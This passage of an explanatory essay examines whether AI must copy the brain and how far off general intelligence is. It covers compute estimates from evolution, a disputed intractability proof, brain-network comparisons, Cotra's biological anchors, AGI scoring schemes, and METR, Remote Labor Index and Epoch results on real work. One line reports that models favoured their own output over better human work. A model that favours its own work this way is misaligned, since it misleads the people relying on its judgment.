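The comparison with evolution also has a practical problem, because evolution involved so much computation. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching the computation in the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the requirement at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, sustained for a year. Even the lowest figure would take more than 4 million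 billion B200 chips.

AI developers don't have to repeat evolution's whole search, though. Evolution selected for surviving offspring, so intelligence improved only when it helped produce them. Each life also provided very little information, chiefly how many descendants an animal left. Training a neural network, by contrast, involves calculating which way to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. So although evolution's success is good evidence that understanding the brain isn't strictly necessary for building intelligence, it is a poor guide to how much work that would take without such understanding.

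### A proof that learning can't work?

In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists announced a proof that training can't produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. If they were right, Sutton's approach would fail for general intelligence whatever computers cost. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who receives examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of bits, and a situation is n bits long. From these examples she has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

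Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set that people might show in situation s. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show 5 of them, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The required margin, ε(n), may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

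Van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier in other ways too. Her examples contain no errors, a suitable, fast program is guaranteed to exist, and she may use any training method, including ones nobody has invented. They argue that if the task is intractable even then, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. They call a task intractable if no method can do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

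The proof works by showing that a fast training method would also solve a puzzle that is already known to be hard:

1. The puzzle consists of examples that pair a string of bits, x, with a single bit, y. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved the result that makes this puzzle NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution would give fast solutions to thousands of well-known problems, including 3-SAT.
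2. Suppose a fast training method for Ingenia's task exists. Give it the puzzle's examples, with each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program beats a coin, the first case is true. If none does, the second is.
4. The training method would then have solved the puzzle quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that nothing can do this, so no such method exists.

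Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the second step. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, and nobody has shown that the puzzle's examples resemble it. The method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. The proof works only if the method must learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this requirement is too strong.

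He checks the point by replacing "human behaviour" with another task. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so the same steps would show that no program can learn to label ImageNet photographs, which programs learned to do in 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only patterns that a fast program can generate. These still include cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from examples. People can carry out such algorithms with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable, and one might use this to try to repair the proof. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody could learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine's failure to do so would not make it less intelligent than people.

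Guerzhoy's rebuttal refutes the proof as published. It does not prove that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and he doesn't claim that it does. A more modest result still holds, that no training method works on every task. To succeed, a method needs an inductive bias (a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others) that suits the task. Convolutional networks, for example, have one that suits photographs.

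Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems are "decoys" that fail even Ingenia's low standard, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Without the proof, these claims depend on experiments, and the results are mixed. For example, models do far worse than people on everyday scenes, but far better than chance.

### Does the refuted hypothesis matter?

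The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the theorem, whose proof rests on a different unproved assumption. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) identifies the assumptions behind arguments of this kind as P ≠ NP and a slightly stronger version that allows for methods that make random choices. Both require only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the much stronger claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new methods for 3-SAT are faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial, so P ≠ NP remains open.

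The refutation does weaken what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. They write that anyone who tries to train a human-like system will need an "astronomical" amount of time and data once situations become realistically complex. NP-hardness alone never implied this, because there is a lot of room between polynomial and exponential growth:

| Length n | n³ steps (polynomial) | 2^√n steps (in between) | 2ⁿ steps (exponential) |
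|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | about 1,000 | 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

The middle column counts as intractable, yet at a length of 100 its running time is the shortest of the three. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason to expect NP-hard problems to behave more like the last column. But the new methods don't provide a quick way to train AI, because using them would require rewriting the learning problem as a 3-SAT problem, which could make it so much longer that the methods save no time.

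Guerzhoy also argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, and P ≠ NP, then the evolution of people on Earth was exponentially unlikely, and we observe it only because of a selection effect. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, which evolution did not have. That reply is fair, but it means the theorem would leave other routes to intelligence open.

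### What engineers could still borrow

If a learner needs a suitable bias, the brain is an obvious place to look for one. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador writes that AI has a history of borrowing ideas from neuroscience, such as neural networks, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. He also lists problems that animals have solved and machines have not. Brains use very little energy, and even simple animals find their way and feed themselves for years without supervision. Social animals cooperate and sometimes act selflessly, which he thinks could help developers design AI that behaves well towards people.

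Some of Zador's reasons to study brains are better than others. Electricity is cheap enough that a data centre can do without the brain's efficiency, much as an aeroplane does without a bird's, but a robot needs that efficiency because it has to carry its battery. Independence is the best reason, since today's robots need help so often.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), by Zador, Doris Tsao and more than twenty colleagues, proposes an embodied Turing test to measure progress on such abilities. To pass, an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump from tree to tree. The test concentrates on abilities that evolved in animals over more than 500 million years, and leaves out language and board games, which are recent and mostly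 human.

The test's great advantage is that no system could pass it just by having read a lot of text. But it measures skill, regardless of how the machine acquired it. Robots learned to walk mainly through trial and error in simulation, and an artificial squirrel might learn to jump the same way, with no help from research on squirrels. That would be evidence against the research programme behind the test.

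Steven Byrnes, who argued for a low estimate of the brain's computing power, has a more specific idea of what to copy. In a 2022 series of essays, he divided the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. In his view, it holds almost no useful knowledge at birth and learns everything by general rules. The steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has its circuits already in place. It supplies hunger, pain, curiosity and social feelings, which determine what the learning part is rewarded for.

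If this is right, premise 2 is less discouraging than it sounds. Most of the detail in an adult brain comes from learning, so an engineer could ignore it and copy only the learning rules, which have to be short enough to fit in the genome. Animal experiments give the division some support. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported that when they redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, cells there began to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. And in 1994 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that young rats still played with one another after losing their whole cortex soon after birth, so the urge to play must come from somewhere else.

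Researchers disagree about how much structure the learning part of the brain has at birth. Zador, who thinks most animal behaviour is inborn, gives evolution a larger role than Byrnes does. The ferret results don't settle this, because a cortex could have some structure at birth and still adapt to unusual input. Byrnes's plan also requires someone to discover the brain's learning rules, which neuroscientists have not yet done.

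The steering part may matter most for a machine's aims. Byrnes and Kokotajlo both think a system could be very capable without it, but that we would have no reason to expect such a system to care about what people care about. On this view, the strongest case for studying the brain is more about understanding where human motives come from than about matching its abilities.

### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

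Engineers might end up copying the brain without trying. If there were only one good way to recognise objects, any network that became good at it would have to find the brain's way. In 2014 this looked likely. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a monkey's temporal lobe that responds to whole objects. They then tried to predict each neuron's response to a picture from the activations of a network that had seen the same picture:

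predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The a's are the activations of the network's units. The researchers fitted the weights, w, using some of the pictures and tested the prediction on others. Networks that were better at naming objects also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The best one explained about half of the variation that wasn't noise, although no one had trained it on brain recordings.

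In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the relation weakened among networks that labelled more than about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly with their first guess. In 2023 Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that it had reversed, with the most accurate networks becoming steadily worse at predicting the same brain area. Those networks relied on different parts of the picture from those that activated the monkeys' neurons. When the researchers trained networks to also rely on the parts people find important, the predictions improved again.

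Early networks may have resembled the brain because the first steps towards recognising objects are much the same for any system. Beyond those steps, there seems to be more than one good method, and training on more photographs doesn't push networks towards the brain's. The networks got better at naming objects while becoming less like the brain, which is direct evidence against premise 3, at least for that task.

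A weighted sum of thousands of a network's activations can fit a neuron's responses even if the network works quite differently from the brain. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks and found that very different designs predicted activity in people's visual cortex about equally well. The networks' training data made more difference. Predicting brain activity well is therefore weak evidence that a network shares the brain's design.

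Psychologists have a similar dispute about behaviour. *The New Associationism* (2026) considers what today's AI could teach us about human learning if it turns out to be a useful model. It acknowledges that AI systems differ from people in their training data, learning rules and mistakes, but argues for using them anyway on the grounds that nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn.

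The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They took a language model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen better than psychologists' specialised models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or rules. The further training also made its activations better at predicting brain scans, though the training data included none.

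Centaur was trained on pairs of situations and human behaviours, which is close to Dr. Ingenia's task, and it predicted human behaviour much better than chance. But it could do this without thinking like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven, and give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to always choose the same letter. Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the sequence of choices and made little use of the instructions.

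Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them over a whole experiment. When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes everything the person has done so far, so it can do well by predicting that they will carry on in the same way. In 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur do the experiments by itself, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. Its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

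## What does the gap say about the distance to general intelligence?

Developers don't have to copy the brain, but forecasters have used it to estimate how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. Some work out how much computing it took to produce a human mind, and when an AI company could afford as much. Others score models against people one ability at a time, or give the models real work and grade the results. Their answers differ widely, partly because they define AGI differently.

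### From the brain to a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith reviewed the brain's computing power. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford it.

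Her simplest estimate starts from one human life. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age, it has by then done

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra doubted that a machine could manage with so little computation. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and babies probably start with expectations that evolution gave them. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, also roughly estimated that human products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore set her middle estimate for this starting point, or "anchor", at 10²⁷ FLOP.

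Her evolution anchor counts all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm doing 10,000 FLOP/s and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

She gave most weight to a third approach, which assumes a neural network that runs on ten times the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and needs more training examples the more parameters it has. The cost then depends on how long each example lasts, meaning how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting a word this takes about a second, but for running a company it may take years. With roughly 10¹⁴ examples of eight hours (about 30,000 seconds) each, training takes

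10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The genome anchor keeps the same computing power but allows only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. By the anchor's logic, a mouse-sized model able to learn new games quickly would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had built one.

The table gives her weights. The middle estimates for the networks and the genome come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

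| Starting point | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

To get a date, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in the example would have cost $300 million billion. By 2045 each trend would have halved the cost about ten times, together reducing it about a million-fold to $300 billion. She thought a project might by then spend up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, which would be enough. Combining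 all the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

### Does the brain's computing tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain runs on, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice only because we don't know how the brain uses it or how a future AGI would.

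The method had also failed before. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's speed. Computers reached that speed roughly on time, but without human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing AGI needs falls as researchers learn more. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers wouldn't wait until 2050 to train a brain-sized network at enormous expense if they could find a cheaper way first.

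The blogger Scott Alexander collected several replies in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Carl Shulman argued that new methods depend largely on computing, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. Christiano used chess to compare better algorithms with better hardware. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner, while modern hardware had cut the price of that much computing by a factor of far more than 1,000. But he said nobody could get a 1995 program to play at the level of 2015, however fast the computer. Chess therefore supports Shulman's view when the goal is to match an old result at a lower price, but it supports Yudkowsky's view of what it takes to get a new one.

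Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the brain could still provide an upper limit on the date. If researchers usually find good methods soon after they have the computing for them, they should match the brain by the time they have as much computing as it needed, and earlier if the brain is inefficient. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, likewise thought that Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early. Yudkowsky's objection weakens an upper limit much less than a best guess, because a method that needs less computing would only bring the date forward. But the limit holds only if the method that needs more computing works at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that GPT-type models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. They have improved much further, though partly because developers added new kinds of training.

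### Why the 2050s now look late

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that most of it had held up. Progress came largely from more computing. Cotra's figures for spending and for the price of computing were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her stranger anchors barely changed the forecast date, because the high and low ones cancelled out. Using only the brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days gives almost the same date.

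Cotra's large mistake was to expect algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Between 2020 and 2025, their efficiency roughly tripled every year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that matching a 2012 network's performance took 44 times less computing seven years later. She assumed slower progress toward general intelligence because it is a less well-defined goal. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

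Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she greatly underestimated growth in the effective computing available for training (actual computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is about 300 billion times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Developers would reach it by 2041 at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but by 2031 at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, he got 2030.

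Alexander writes that most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and by 2022 Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040. So the 2050s look late compared with other forecasts, though those could also be wrong. The growth in computing and efficiency has been measured, but it may not continue. Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever.

Cotra had given less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now think most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out that her model was overconfident partly because it treated some growth rates as fixed numbers, so her uncertainty about them didn't widen the range of dates. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to replace deep learning. Alexander finds that none has, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050.

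### After 10²⁴ FLOP

Training runs have already used more computing than the lifetime anchor's original figure. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022, equal to two and a half human lifetimes if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. PaLM was far from matching an adult, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of 2022. This conclusion depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, PaLM's training would equal 250 lifetimes, and at 10¹⁷ only a fortieth of one.

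Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is harder to check because it is based on the algorithms of 2020. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 (10²⁶ × 3⁵), so developers have probably passed the adjusted figure too. AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, although a new technology can take years to change an economy.

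If the brain's computing is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain gets more out of its computing than these training runs did, perhaps for the same reasons that children need so little data. But this is little help in predicting when machines will reach general intelligence. Researchers might take decades to find what is missing, or they might make up for it by continuing to add computing.

### Scoring a mind one ability at a time

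Another approach is to compare what people and models can do, leaving aside the brain's hardware. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else. The paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It takes ten abilities from the theory and makes each worth a tenth of the total score.

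| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
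| Storing long-term memories | Recalling the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Picking out a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Judging whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Naming a colour as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

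GPT-5's score is more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher. GPT-5 got no marks for visual reasoning, such as mentally folding a sheet of paper, or for working out an unstated rule from feedback. Full marks for those two abilities would add only three points, though newer models do far better on similar tests, such as BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3. Storing long-term memories is worth ten points, and models still learn nothing lasting from their conversations except what they or their software write down.

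Hendrycks and colleagues left some things out of their definition on purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory human abilities that they dropped from a standard list of 16. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes acting independently. A model could therefore score 100% and still need someone to tell it what to do next. The paper adds that the definition doesn't settle whether a model may rely on a person's prompts, and doesn't require it to cope with new conditions, which is different from covering many areas.

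### What an average hides

Suppose a system gets full marks for nine abilities and none for storing long-term memories. Its average is

(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that this is further from an educated adult than it sounds. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, he kept his above-average intelligence but could no longer form lasting memories of events. He did not recognise people he had met many times since the operation, and he needed care for the rest of his life.

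*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes measures that penalize such gaps. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the product zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. His overall score averages results from a range of formulas, from the ordinary average to much stricter ones. GPT-4 scores 7% overall and GPT-5 scores 24%, although the ordinary average of the GPT-5 scores he used was 58%.

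The stricter formulas are also flawed, because their results depend heavily on the tiny number that replaces a zero score. If that number is a millionth of full marks, the system with nine perfect abilities and one zero has a geometric mean of 25%. If it is 1%, the mean is 63%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

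Neither kind of score can be used to predict how long general intelligence will take. If the system with nine perfect abilities learned to store memories even at 30% of the adult level, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 89%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 90% to 93%. A single invention could bring that improvement within a year, or nobody might find it for decades.

### Can models do real work?

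Tests of real work avoid the problem of how to weight abilities, because a model without memory will fail a project that needs it. The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon used by METR, which evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach a month of work in about ten months and a year of work in about two years.

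METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that people finished most of the tasks behind the original time horizons in 8 hours or less, so estimates of longer horizons depend on newer tests. A 50% success rate would also be too low for most jobs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the results to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers, a much broader claim than software tasks can support.

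Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, but warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR reports that models are improving on such tasks too. Part of the recent speed-up may also be temporary, since developers have been shifting more of their computing to reinforcement learning and can't increase its share forever.

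The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, and people judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded in about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team. Each project also comes with a finished description of what the client wants, whereas an employee often has to find that out.

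Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When staff graded the models' work by hand against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and were poor at picking out the important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

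The study covers one small organisation, whose staff chose the tasks and set the standard. It doesn't measure how much time an employee would save by correcting a model's draft, which could be a lot at 82%. But two models with similar benchmark scores differed by 17 points, which is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of job performance.

This weakness at judging results matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker catches bad attempts. In Epoch's research tasks, the model has to identify misleading charts and dull results itself.

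### Do the remaining gaps need new methods?

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, among others, think that today's language models lack something basic that more training of the same kind won't supply. The best evidence is that some gaps have persisted despite huge increases in scale. GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 at storing new memories, video generators still can't predict whether a box will fall off a table, and robots remain slow and unreliable with unfamiliar objects.

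Other gaps that looked equally basic have closed quickly. Models went from near zero to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within a year, partly because software let them keep their earlier reasoning. Better software around the same kind of model may therefore be enough to close a memory gap, at least for knowledge that a model can write down.

Even if new methods are necessary, AGI need not be far off. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's dates are too early only if researchers can't find the missing ideas within several decades. He also complains that people who say AI lacks "true understanding" rarely define the term precisely enough to predict which tasks machines will fail at. Yudkowsky expected new methods and took this as a reason for earlier dates. So the disagreement is also about how quickly researchers find ideas once they know what is missing, and there are too few past cases to settle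 that.

AI may speed up the search. In 2023 Tom Davidson added this effect to Cotra's model, and the middle date moved from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that AI will seriously accelerate its own development once it can handle projects that take a few weeks to a few months. If METR's trend continues, that could happen in 2027, though Alexander cautions that METR's horizons don't translate directly to real projects.

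METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, which make up much of AI research. Epoch's results suggest that models are much weaker at choosing what to investigate and recognising a good answer. If people still have to do that part, it will limit how much AI can speed up research. For example, if AI made four-fifths of a project instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times faster.

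### Does AGI need hands?

Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is reasonable for people, since someone who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent. It is less convincing for robots, because much of what they lack is control, which the brain provides in people. A definition that leaves out control excludes one of the abilities Moravec's paradox is about.

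There is still a practical reason to measure mental abilities separately. An AI that could do all the research and office work in the world but couldn't cook would have enormous effects, and people would want a word for it. How far away AGI seems depends on which achievement someone has in mind:

| If AGI means | Closest measure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A high average across an adult's mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | 57% (GPT-5) |
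| No serious weakness in any of them | Fourati | 24% (GPT-5) |
| Completing freelance projects as well as a professional | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Meeting an employer's standard in research work | Epoch AI's own tasks | Not met on any task |
| Physical work as well | Robot trials | Commercial use in a few narrow jobs |

The percentages aren't on a common scale, and 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work. But the order of the rows matters for forecasts. Someone whose definition of AGI requires only good mental abilities on average could reasonably expect it within a few years, while someone whose definition includes plumbing and nursing has to wait for robots too.

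In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, changing the question moved the combined forecast by 69 years. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The difference is evidence that many researchers don't have a settled forecast, and that a single date for AGI means little without the exact question.

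Cotra's transformative AI is a different goal again, because AI could transform the economy while still being worse than a child at some things. A model could also pass every test of an adult's mental abilities and change the economy little for years, if it cost too much to run or companies didn't trust it to work alone.
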